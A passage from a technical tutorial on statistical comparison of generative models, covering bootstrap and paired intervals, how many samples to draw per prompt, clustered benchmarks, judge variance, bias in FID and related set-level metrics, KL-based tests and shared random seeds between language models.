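Hemmat and colleagues give a separate error bar for each model, so readers can only make unpaired comparisons. The best ORCA model leads REPA, an earlier training technique, by 1.6 points. The published standard deviations give that lead an interval of −1.0 to 4.2 points, so it is not significant even before any correction. The 4.4-point lead over a model with ordinary training is less likely to be due to chance, at 3.3 standard errors by the published figures. Pairing by prompt would narrow both intervals if the models do badly on the same prompts, but keeping each prompt's four images together when resampling would widen them. Per-image results for both models would show which effect is larger. Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars also leave out variation between training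 runs.

### How many samples to draw

The best K depends on the relative sizes of data noise and prediction noise, which the evaluator can estimate from a pilot run with at least two samples per target. To estimate $\sigma_P^2$, the evaluator adds the two methods' within-target variances and averages the sums over targets. To estimate $\sigma_D^2$, the evaluator takes the variance of the per-target differences and subtracts the estimate of $\sigma_P^2/K$. The subtraction matters when K is small. In Wang's tests with five samples per problem on MATH500, omitting it gave a typical error of 70% in the data variance, even with 2,000 resampled problems. The subtraction is only for planning, because an interval for new targets must include both kinds of noise.

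Indeed expresses the balance as an intraclass correlation, $\rho_D=\sigma_D^2/(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_P^2)$. Compared with one sample per target, K samples multiply the width of the interval by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho_D}{K}}$$

This factor cannot fall below $\sqrt{\rho_D}$. In the worked example, $\rho_D$ is 0.2, so four samples reduce the width to 63% of its single-sample value, 16 reduce it to 50%, and no number of samples can reduce it below 45%.

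Measured values of $\rho_D$ vary widely. To compare step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, Indeed ran five small models five times each on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro and used a paired cluster bootstrap. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, $\rho_D$ was 0.89, and using five runs instead of one narrowed the interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, $\rho_D$ was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 1.0 point, with an interval of −1.6 to −0.4. Partly because $\rho_D$ can't be estimated from a single run, Indeed recommends starting with three or five.

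Tasks with similar average accuracy can differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated samples and how much from the questions. NIST found that a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacies task, but their average performance varied more between questions. Extra samples per question would therefore help more on the fallacies task.

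If a new target costs no more than another sample, new targets are the better choice. With 800 samples per model, 200 prompts answered four times give a standard error of 2.2 points in the worked example, while 800 prompts answered once give 1.8. But good prompts can be expensive to write. If adding a target costs $c_T$ and one more sample from both methods costs $c_S$, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

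$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_S}\cdot\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2}}$$

rounded to a whole number of at least 1. In the worked example, a prompt that costs 16 times as much as a pair of samples would justify K = 8.

When no more targets are available, sampling each target repeatedly can still help a lot. Miller calculates the smallest difference that an evaluation with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. Going from one to ten answers per question lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Correcting the arithmetic error in Miller's variance changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

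Miller also notes that repeated sampling is unnecessary when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or part of a word), because its probability for the correct token is already its expected score, with no prediction noise. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good substitute for repeated sampling. If a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, which removes the prediction noise but raises the data variance to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and averaging several answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

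### Unequal numbers of samples

The methods do not need the same number of samples. If the method has $K_A$ samples per target and the baseline has $K_B$, with prediction variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the variance of the delta is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{N}$$

In the worked example, 16 samples from the method and one from the baseline give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for one sample each and 1.8 for 16 each. Most of the remaining prediction noise comes from the baseline, so more samples from the method would hardly reduce the standard error.

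The number of samples can also differ between targets, for instance after timeouts. Averaging within targets first gives every target equal weight, while pooling all samples gives more weight to targets with more samples. If a model succeeds in all eight attempts at one prompt and fails in both attempts at another, the average of the two prompts' success rates is 50%, but the pooled average is 80%. The cluster bootstrap works with either average, as long as each round uses the same one as the reported delta.

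### Best-of-K and majority-vote scores

Some scores depend on all the samples for a target. A best-of-K score counts a target as solved if any of its K samples is right, which makes sense when a program can check the answers. Majority voting scores the most common answer. Both methods give one score per target, so the bootstrap should resample targets with those scores.

When a bootstrap redraws the samples within each target with replacement, the resampled best-of-K scores centre below the observed score. For example, if one of four samples is right, a draw of four misses it with probability (3/4)⁴, so the target counts as unsolved in about 32% of the rounds. Within-target and two-level bootstraps both have this problem.

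If K samples are available and c of them are right, the standard estimate of the best-of-k score for a smaller k is

$$1-\binom{K-c}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

With 2 right answers out of 16, the estimated best-of-4 score is 45%. This formula allows a fair comparison between a method with 16 samples per target and a baseline with four, because it gives both a best-of-4 score.

Best-of-K scores measure something different from average accuracy, and the delta between two models can even change sign. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question on each attempt, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but the first has the higher best-of-K score from K = 7 onwards. Majority votes also differ from average accuracy. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of success on each attempt,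 the majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time. When Indeed bootstrapped majority votes of three runs in its simulation, the intervals contained the single-run accuracy in only 6.7% of trials.

### Targets that come in groups

When targets depend on one another, the bootstrap draws whole groups of related targets, with all their samples. MGSM, for example, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If two models answer every version four times, the resampling unit is one problem with its 80 answers.

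Besides DROP, Miller measured how much such groups increase the standard error of a single model's score on two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

For groups of m questions whose scores have correlation r, the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)r). This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same MGSM problem. RACE-H, a reading test, has only three or four questions per passage and an implied correlation of about 0.09, so the correction is small.

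The ratio for a delta can be quite different, because pairing removes any difficulty that affects both models equally. Miller's formula for the delta uses the differences $d_{i,c}$, where c is the group and i is the question within it:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

Kotawala applied a similar correction to paired differences on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as groups. With an average of 859 questions per subject, even a within-subject correlation of 0.001 would increase the standard error by 36%. The correction mattered most for three pairs of neighbouring models, whose differences clearly varied by subject.

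Drawing subjects at random is appropriate if the claim should extend to other subjects. If the claim is only about these 14, the bootstrap should keep all of them and draw questions within each, as with GenEval's categories. The case for drawing groups at random is clearer when the groups are passages or translated problems, because the benchmark could easily have used other passages or problems.

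The resampling unit should stay the same throughout a study, unless the claims differ in scope. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples whole tasks for its main comparisons but individual matched results for some secondary ones, so the interval widths are not directly comparable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* resamples runners in its main analysis, but for paired comparisons between prompting styles it resamples single cases without keeping each runner's cases together. Those intervals would be too narrow if the effect of prompting style differed between runners. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and always resampled the questions rather than the 180 prompts.

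Many samples per group cannot make up for having few groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* has 84 generations for each of only 20 items. For one effect on refusals, the percentile interval (0.04 to 1.03) excluded zero, but a studentised bootstrap gave a P value of 0.062. For a rarer outcome, compliance with harmful requests, the statistical model could not be fitted in 26 of 1,000 resamples. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests defences against online manipulation on 20 families of scenarios and applies the same draws of families to every model. It says its intervals show variation across these constructed families and should not be read as guarantees about real use.

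### A judge that scores every target

When one language model judges all the answers, its errors can affect every target at once. Resampling targets cannot measure this variation, and adding targets or samples will not reduce it. Messing estimated it by having several judges score the same answers with different wordings of the instructions. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

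Intervals based on one judge and one wording become less reliable as the data grow, because they narrow around the result for that particular judge and wording. Messing used matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and defined the true value as the average over three judges and five wordings. The intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

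On a safety benchmark with 141 items, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Increasing K is therefore a poor use of money when most of the variation comes from the judge.

These figures are for average scores, not paired deltas. Subtracting one method's score from the other's cancels a judge's leniency if it is equal towards both methods, but does not cancel a preference for one method's style. Messing notes that the framework does not yet model this interaction between judge and model. An evaluator can check for it by having several judges score the same samples and computing the delta separately for each judge.

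## Metrics that score a whole set of samples

Evaluations of two image generators that take no prompts may share only the reference set of real images. A bootstrap can still estimate how much the difference between the generators' scores varies by chance. But with some metrics that score a whole set, resampling also shifts the score, so a percentile interval can exclude even the observed value.

### FID and MMD

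FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images through their features. Inception V3, a network trained to classify photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers. The evaluator calculates the mean $M_R$ and covariance matrix $C_R$ of these features over the reference images, and $M_G$ and $C_G$ over the generated images:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert M_R-M_G\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C_R+C_G-2\,(C_R C_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

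Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the reference images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have 0.5 and 1.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

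The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two samples are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ from the generator, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathrm{E}[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)]+\mathrm{E}[k(y,y')]$$

MMD is small when a generated sample resembles a real one about as much as samples of the same kind resemble each other. Averaging the kernel over all pairs except those that match a sample with itself gives an unbiased estimate. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is an MMD computed on Inception features with a cubic polynomial kernel.

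Neither metric gives a score to a single image. One image has no covariance, and its effect on the total depends on the rest of the set. A very bright image may lower the FID of a set that is too dark and raise the FID of one that is already too bright. There are therefore no per-image scores to subtract, and the bootstrap has to recompute the metric on whole sets:

```
repeat B times:
    gen_m = n_m random rows of the method's features, with replacement
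    gen_b = n_b random rows of the baseline's features, with replacement
    ref   = the full reference set, or one random draw from it
    delta = FID(ref, gen_m) - FID(ref, gen_b)
    save delta
```

If both models generate images for the same captions, the captions are targets, and each bootstrap replicate can use the same resampled captions for both models, as it does with sentences for BLEU.

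### The shared reference set

An evaluator can keep the reference set fixed or resample it. If it stays fixed, only the generated images vary between bootstrap rounds, so the interval reflects how much the result would vary if the same two models generated new images and were scored against the same real ones. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, keep it fixed, arguing that proper comparisons use a fixed set of real images, whose mean and covariance are then not random.

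Resampling the reference set extends the claim to other real images from the same source. Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, treat the real images as a finite sample from an unknown distribution and regard that sampling as the main source of uncertainty. Resampling the reference set probably matters little with 70,000 photographs and a lot with a few hundred medical scans. A claim about new real images also requires a reference set that wasn't used to train either model, because a model that copied its training images would score well on any resample of them.

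If the bootstrap also resamples the reference set, each round must score both models against the same reference draw. Suppose the metric is the squared difference between means on a single feature, and 400 reference images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their mean has a standard error of 0.05. The method's images have a mean of 0.5 and the baseline's 0.6, which gives distances of 0.25 and 0.36 and a delta of −0.11. A draw with a slightly higher reference mean reduces both distances, so most of the change cancels in the delta. With one shared reference draw per round, the delta has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01. With separate draws it would be about 0.08, large enough for a 95% interval to include zero.

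Sharing the draw can also widen the interval. If the baseline's mean were −0.6, a higher reference mean would improve the method's score and worsen the baseline's, and the standard deviation would be 0.11 with a shared draw. Sharing the draw would still be correct, for the same reason that pairing is correct when two models' scores are negatively correlated.

Some papers use "paired" in a different sense. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (Chalcroft, 2026) reports intervals from a "paired real-versus-generated bootstrap", which resamples the real and generated features for one model. The pair is the real set and the generated set, so the interval is for that model's FID, not for the difference in FID between two models.

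### Why the bootstrap raises FID

In *Bernoulli Flow Models*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare their Bernoulli Flow Model (BFM) with the earlier Binary Latent Diffusion (BLD). Both are image generators that work on binary codes. They generated 50,000 images with each model, drew 50 resamples of the generated features, and kept the reference statistics fixed. The first four columns of numbers are theirs, and the reflected intervals are calculated from them with the formula below.

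| Dataset and model | FID of all 50,000 | Bootstrap mean | Bootstrap standard deviation | 95% percentile interval | Reflected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms, BFM | 5.86 | 6.14 | 0.04 | 6.03 to 6.22 | 5.50 to 5.69 |
| Bedrooms, BLD | 6.21 | 6.48 | 0.04 | 6.39 to 6.55 | 5.87 to 6.03 |
| Churches, BFM | 5.32 | 5.59 | 0.04 | 5.50 to 5.67 | 4.97 to 5.14 |
| Churches, BLD | 5.47 | 5.71 | 0.03 | 5.66 to 5.77 | 5.17 to 5.28 |
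| Faces, BFM | 10.87 | 11.21 | 0.08 | 11.11 to 11.36 | 10.38 to 10.63 |
| Faces, BLD | 11.46 | 11.79 | 0.07 | 11.71 to 11.94 | 10.98 to 11.21 |

All six percentile intervals lie entirely above the FID of the full sample. For BFM on the bedroom images, the bootstrap mean is seven standard deviations too high.

The cause is a bias that FID has even without a bootstrap. The generated mean $M_G$ comes from N images and so contains some random error. The error is equally likely to point in any direction, but it adds to the squared distance on average:

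$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert M_R-\hat M_G\rVert^2=\lVert M_R-M_G\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(C_G)}{N}$$

Errors in the covariance matrix have a similar effect, and the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Chong and Forsyth give the general argument. FID is a smooth function of averages. Errors in those averages cancel to first order, but their squares do not, and the expected square is proportional to 1/N. The expected FID from N generated images is therefore approximately

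$$\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}$$

where FID∞ is the value with unlimited generated images and K depends on the generator.

The bias can be much larger than the random variation. Chalcroft repeatedly computed the FID between two separate sets of 10,000 real chest X-rays from the same collection. A perfect generator could not do better than these real images, yet the FID averaged 2.31, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

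The FID of the 50,000 generated images is already too high by about K/N. Each bootstrap resample draws N images from this set as if it were the whole population, which adds roughly another K/N. The difference between the bootstrap mean and the original FID, 6.14 − 5.86 = 0.28, therefore estimates the bias in the original FID.

Mo and colleagues attribute the increase to the smaller number of unique images in each resample. A resample of 50,000 contains only about 31,600 different images, but the loss is greater than the drop to 31,600 because some images count three or four times and others once. A total bias of 2K/N is what 25,000 fresh images would have.

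The reflected, or basic, bootstrap interval corrects for the shift. It assumes that the observed score exceeds the true one by about as much as the resampled scores exceed the observed one. Its endpoints are twice the observed score minus each percentile, in reverse order. For BFM on bedrooms, these are 2 × 5.86 − 6.22 = 5.50 and 2 × 5.86 − 6.03 = 5.69. The published 5.86 falls outside this interval because the interval estimates FID∞, which is about 5.58. To describe how much FID varies between fresh sets of 50,000 images, the evaluator can use 5.86 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or 5.78 to 5.94.

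BCa is no help here, because almost certainly none of the resampled values lie below the observed one, which makes its bias correction infinite.

The standard deviations look more trustworthy than the percentiles. Chong and Forsyth generated 50 fresh sets of 50,000 images with each of five models and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06, similar to the bootstrap's 0.03 to 0.08. Their models are different from the bootstrapped ones, so this is only a rough check. With 50 resamples, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are close to the most extreme values drawn and would change noticeably with another random seed.

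### How much of the bias cancels in a delta

Most of the shift disappears when the evaluator subtracts one model's FID from the other's. On the bedroom images, BFM leads BLD by 0.35 on the full samples and by 0.34 on the bootstrap means. The leads are 0.15 and 0.12 on churches, and 0.59 and 0.58 on faces.

If the bootstrap resamples the two generated sets independently, the variance of the delta is the sum of the two FIDs' variances. For bedrooms, the delta's standard error is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, and an interval centred on the observed delta runs from −0.46 to −0.24. The interval runs from −0.25 to −0.05 for churches and from −0.80 to −0.38 for faces. These intervals are approximate because the published standard deviations have only one significant figure. All three exclude zero and favour BFM, even for churches, where the separate percentile intervals overlap. The intervals apply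 to these two trained models and this reference set, not to retrained models.

The bias in FID cancels only if both models have the same number of samples. If a method like BFM had 50,000 images and the baseline had only 10,000, a bias K/N of 0.28 at 50,000 would rise to 1.4 at 10,000. The difference of 1.1 points would be three times the method's lead of 0.35. Such a difference always favours the model with more images. Some papers report FID for 50,000 images and others for 10,000, so copying a baseline's score from another paper can introduce this error.

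Equal sample sizes are not always enough, because K also depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with the same architecture and found that one had the better FID at smaller sample sizes and the other at larger ones. Their conclusion that no comparison at a fixed N is reliable seems too strict for BFM and BLD, whose estimated biases differ by only 0.01 to 0.03. Still, 0.03 is a fifth of the lead on churches, so it is worth comparing the mean of the resampled deltas with the observed delta. If the gap between them is large relative to the standard error, the reflected interval is a better choice than one centred on the observed delta.

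### Larger resamples, subsampling and extrapolation

One possible remedy is to draw enough images to make up for the duplicates. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports FID for 10,000 generated images, a common choice known as FID-10k. To get about 10,000 different images in each resample, an evaluator would need a pool of about 15,823 images and the same number of draws, because each image has a 63.2% chance of appearing in a resample the same size as the pool.

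Drawing 15,823 images with replacement from a pool of 15,823 reduces the bias but does not remove it. The pool's own FID has a bias of K/15,823, and resampling adds the same amount again. The total equals the bias of an FID computed from about 7,900 fresh images, and is 26% more than the bias of FID-10k. The spread is about 20% too narrow for FID-10k because it reflects 15,823 draws instead of 10,000. Drawing still more images from the same pool brings the resampled FIDs closer to the pool's own FID, but also shrinks their spread towards zero.

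Subsampling avoids duplicates by drawing m of the N images without replacement. These smaller sets have a larger bias, K/m. When m is N/2, the bias is 2K/N, the same as in the ordinary bootstrap. For BFM on bedrooms, subsets of 25,000 different images would also have a mean FID of about 6.14. The shift therefore occurs because each resample contains less information, whether or not any images repeat.

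Subsets are still useful for estimating the spread, after a correction for their size and for their overlap with one another. If the deltas from subsets have standard deviation s, the standard error for the full sets is

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{N-m}}$$

The factor is 0.5 for subsets of 10,000 drawn from 50,000 samples and 1 for half-size subsets. The evaluator then centres the interval on the delta from the full sets, not on the mean delta from the subsets.

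Chong and Forsyth remove most of the bias by extrapolation. They generate 50,000 images and compute FID on 15 sets of increasing size, from 5,000 to 50,000. Then they fit a straight line to FID against 1/N and use its value at 1/N = 0 as the estimate of FID∞. Sizes evenly spaced in N worked better than sizes evenly spaced in 1/N, which put too many points among the small, noisy sets. To test the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured values for all their models.

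The extrapolation corrects the bias only if the smaller sets are drawn without replacement. The pseudo-code does this by shuffling the images and taking the first m, but the text mentions sampling with replacement. Sets drawn with replacement have an expected FID of FID∞ + K/N + K/m, where N is the size of the pool. Extending m to infinity removes only K/m, so the result is the FID of the full pool. For BFM on bedrooms, that would be 5.86 instead of about 5.58.

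To get an interval, Chong and Forsyth recommend repeating the whole extrapolation several times. They also replace the generator's random starting points with a Sobol sequence, which covers the space more evenly. For BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, this lowered the standard deviation of FID from 0.056 to 0.042. A bootstrap that treats the resulting images as independent would not reflect the reduction, because they no longer are. Repeating the calculation with differently scrambled sequences gives a valid estimate of the spread.

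Switching to KID removes the bias from the estimate but not from the bootstrap. The unbiased formula leaves out pairs that match an image with itself, but a resample can contain the same image in two rows. Any two rows hold the same image with probability 1/n, and the kernel usually gives identical images a high similarity, so the resampled KID is biased upward by an amount of order 1/n.

### Uniqueness, diversity and nearest neighbours

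Bootstrap resampling creates duplicates, which most distort metrics that count them. Uniqueness is the share of different items in a generated set, and chemists use it to detect models that keep proposing the same molecules. If a model generates 1,000 different molecules, its uniqueness is 100%. But a bootstrap resample contains about 632 different molecules, and the 95% percentile interval is roughly 61% to 65%.

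Here the error does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the baseline also generates 1,000 molecules, of which 600 appear once and 200 appear twice. Its uniqueness is 80%, so the method, at 100%, leads by 20 points. A molecule that appears twice has an 86.5% chance of being in a resample, compared with 63.2% for one that appears once. The baseline's resampled uniqueness is therefore about 55%, compared with about 63% for the method, and the lead falls to about 8 points.

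Subsets drawn without replacement give correct uniqueness values, but for a smaller sample size. With subsets of 500 molecules from each model, the method would have 100% uniqueness and the baseline about 90%, because most molecules repeated in the baseline's full set would appear only once in its subset. Uniqueness depends on the number of samples, so the safest approach is to fix that number, generate several independent batches of that size with each model, and calculate the standard error from the variation between batches.

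Diversity is often measured as the average distance between two generated samples. Two rows of a bootstrap resample of size n have a 1/n chance of being copies of the same sample, which puts them at distance zero, so resampling multiplies the average by 1 − 1/n in expectation. This lowers it by 10% for ten samples and by a negligible 0.1% for 1,000. The delta shrinks by the same factor if both sets are the same size.

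The Inception Score measures diversity in another way. The score is high when a classifier is confident about each image but gives different labels to different images. Chong and Forsyth prove that it is too low on average, again by an amount that depends on the generator and is proportional to 1/N. A finite set makes the mix of labels look less varied than it is, so the bootstrap should lower the score further.

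Bootstrap resampling distorts metrics that use the distance from each generated sample to its nearest neighbour in the same set. About 63% of the rows in a resample have an exact copy elsewhere in it, so this distance falls to zero for them. The distance from a generated sample to its nearest training image, which is useful for checking whether a model has memorised its training data, avoids this problem if the training set stays fixed. Each generated sample then has its own score, and the ordinary unpaired bootstrap works.

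Papers often report precision and recall alongside FID. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to the real ones. With a fixed reference set, each generated image scores 0 or 1, so the evaluator can bootstrap by resampling each model's generated images separately. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to the generated ones. If both generated sets stay fixed, each real image scores 0 or 1 for each model, so the evaluator can pair the two models' scores by real image. The resulting paired interval covers variation in the real images but not in the generated ones.

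### A test for the difference between two MMDs

MMD also allows a form of pairing by real image. In the difference between two squared MMDs, the term for similarity within the reference set is the same for both models and cancels. If a and a′ are samples from the method, and b and b′ from the baseline, the delta is

$$\mathrm{E}[k(a,a')]-\mathrm{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_a[k(x,a)]-\mathrm{E}_b[k(x,b)]\big]$$

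The last term is an average over reference samples. Each reference sample contributes its average similarity to the method's samples minus its average similarity to the baseline's samples.

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, use this shared reference set in a formal test. They show that for large samples the two MMD estimates follow a joint bell curve, and they derive formulas for its variances and covariance. With m samples in each set, the test statistic is

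$$z=\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_A-\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_B\big)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}}}$$

The denominator has the same form as the paired standard error for ordinary scores. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ comes entirely from the shared reference samples, since the models generate their own samples independently. Because the formula gives the variance directly, the test needs no resampling and so avoids the problem of duplicates.

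A simpler test would split the reference set in half and use one half for each model, which makes the covariance zero. Bounliphone and colleagues compared the two tests on simulated two-dimensional data, moving the reference distribution in steps from one model's position to the other's. The test with the shared reference set detected the closer model more often. With splitting, each MMD uses only half of the reference data, and errors in the reference no longer cancel. If the reference noise in the two MMDs has a correlation of 0.8, splitting multiplies that noise's contribution to the variance of the delta by ten.

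The test also gave sensible results on real models. Bounliphone and colleagues compared five variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, with a standard version, using 20,000 handwritten digits as the reference set. The test favored the same model as a likelihood-based measure in all five comparisons. In four, it also favored the model whose internal features produced the more accurate classifier. In the fifth, the two classifiers' accuracies were within their error margins.

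The formula assumes, realistically, that neither model matches the reference distribution exactly. It also assumes that the samples are large enough for the normal approximation to hold. The choice of kernel affects how easily the test detects a difference. Extending the approach to nearest-neighbour statistics is hard because their standard tests rely on counting arguments for two sets of samples, and comparing two models involves three.

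### A difference that becomes a paired mean

Gao and colleagues use a distance for which the comparison reduces to an ordinary paired analysis. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a model's probability density a(y) fits the true density p(y):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,a)=\mathrm{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p(y)]-\mathrm{E}_{y\sim p}[\log a(y)]$$

The term with log p(y) is very hard to estimate for images because nobody knows the true density. But it is the same for every model, so it cancels in a difference. With n real test points $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the baseline's divergence minus the method's has the unbiased estimate

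$$\hat\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log a(y_i)-\log b(y_i)\big]$$

where b is the baseline's density. A positive value favours the method. Each test point gives one difference, so the usual standard error applies, and so does the paired bootstrap. The analysis needs no generated samples and therefore has no prediction noise. Gao and colleagues prove that, within a large family of distances called f-divergences, only the KL divergence allows this cancellation.

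They tested the method on simulated ten-dimensional data with 1,000 test points, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Their intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage. Intervals based on MMD were also valid but detected fewer differences. When they estimated each model's KL divergence separately, or estimated the Wasserstein distance directly, the subsampling intervals did not have the right coverage. The bias of the direct Wasserstein estimate shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions would take about 1,000 times as much data. FID's bias shrinks much faster, as 1/N, because FID reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance matrix.

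On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The FID was 4.67 with 50 steps and 4.16 with 100 steps. The 90% interval for the KL difference was −17.40 to −16.63, clearly in favour of 100 steps, but the interval for the difference in KID included zero.

KL and FID can disagree about which model is better, so KL is not just a more sensitive version of FID. In the same experiment, a normalizing flow, another type of image generator, had a much better FID than a variational autoencoder (83 compared with 176) but did far worse by KL. The flow was about 133,000 units behind the 100-step diffusion model, while the autoencoder was about 8,500 behind. KL heavily penalises a model that gives a very low density to some real images, even if the images it generates look good.

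The method also requires a density for every test point. Language models, normalizing flows, and diffusion models with a reversible sampling process provide one directly. When Gao and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a version that stores its numbers at lower precision, the interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.008, so there was no significant loss. Generative adversarial networks, such as the BigGAN model above, produce images without a usable density, so comparing them requires a sample-based metric such as FID or MMD.

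## Sharing random seeds, in generation and in training

Two models that answer the same prompt still make separate random choices, so one may be luckier than the other. An evaluator can remove some of this luck by giving both models the same random numbers, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of matched runs in the training of AI agents, traces the technique to work from 1953 and notes that its benefit depends on the covariance the shared numbers produce.

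### How two language models can share noise

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use a sampler that keeps the randomness separate from the probabilities. For each token t with probability $p_t$, it draws a random number $U_t$ from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the largest value of

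$$\log p_t + U_t$$

This rule picks each token with exactly its intended probability. To share noise, both models add the same values of $U_t$ to their own log-probabilities at each step.

Suppose one model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while another gives them 70% and 30%. The first model picks A when $U_A-U_B$ is above log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the second when it is above log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the second picks A whenever the first does. With the same noise, they pick different tokens 10% of the time, compared with 46% if each has its own noise.

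Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate the idea with an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With separate noise, the copies answer some prompts differently, and the evaluator may need many answers to establish that they are equally accurate. The copies give the same answer every time if they share noise, so the delta is exactly zero. Sharing noise does not change the expected delta, because each model's distribution of answers stays the same.

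Other samplers benefit less from shared seeds. A common alternative lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and picks the token at a random point u. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that two models can share u exactly without getting the full benefit, because a change in one token's probability shifts all the tokens after it. Suppose one model gives four tokens 25% each, and the other gives them 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. The models agree 25% of the time with separate noise, 70% with a shared u and 85% with shared Gumbel noise, and no method can make them agree more than 90% of the time.

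The last figure is typical of Gumbel noise. Let D be the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences (0.1 here). The best possible agreement is 1 − D. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves that shared Gumbel noise achieves at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), or 82% here.

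### The effect on the variance

Pairing by prompt removes shared difficulty from the delta but leaves the prediction noise of both models. Sharing noise reduces that remainder. Let c be the covariance between the two models' scores when they answer the same prompt with the same noise, averaged over prompts. With N prompts and K samples for each, the earlier formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{delta})=\frac{\sigma_D^2+(\sigma_P^2-2c)/K}{N}$$

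In the worked example with several samples per target, $\sigma_D^2$ was 0.05 and $\sigma_P^2$ was 0.20, with each model contributing half of the prediction variance. If shared noise gives the two models' answers to a prompt an average covariance of 0.05, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.7 points with one sample per prompt, and from 2.2 to 1.9 with four. The gain shrinks as K grows because averaging already reduces the same noise.

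Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the identity with the full covariance between the two scores instead of c. This is correct for a single prompt. Across many prompts, the full covariance also includes the effect of shared prompt difficulty. Evaluating both models on the same prompts already cancels that effect, even without shared noise, so their version overstates the gain from sharing noise.

They prove that c is positive in two cases. If every answer is one of two tokens, as in a true-or-false test, sharing Gumbel noise always helps. For models with success rates of 60% and 70% on a prompt, it reduces the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09. Sampling would be unnecessary here, though, because an evaluator could use the models' probabilities directly, as in Miller's multiple-choice case. If the answer is a single token from a larger vocabulary, sharing helps when the two models'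 probabilities are close enough.

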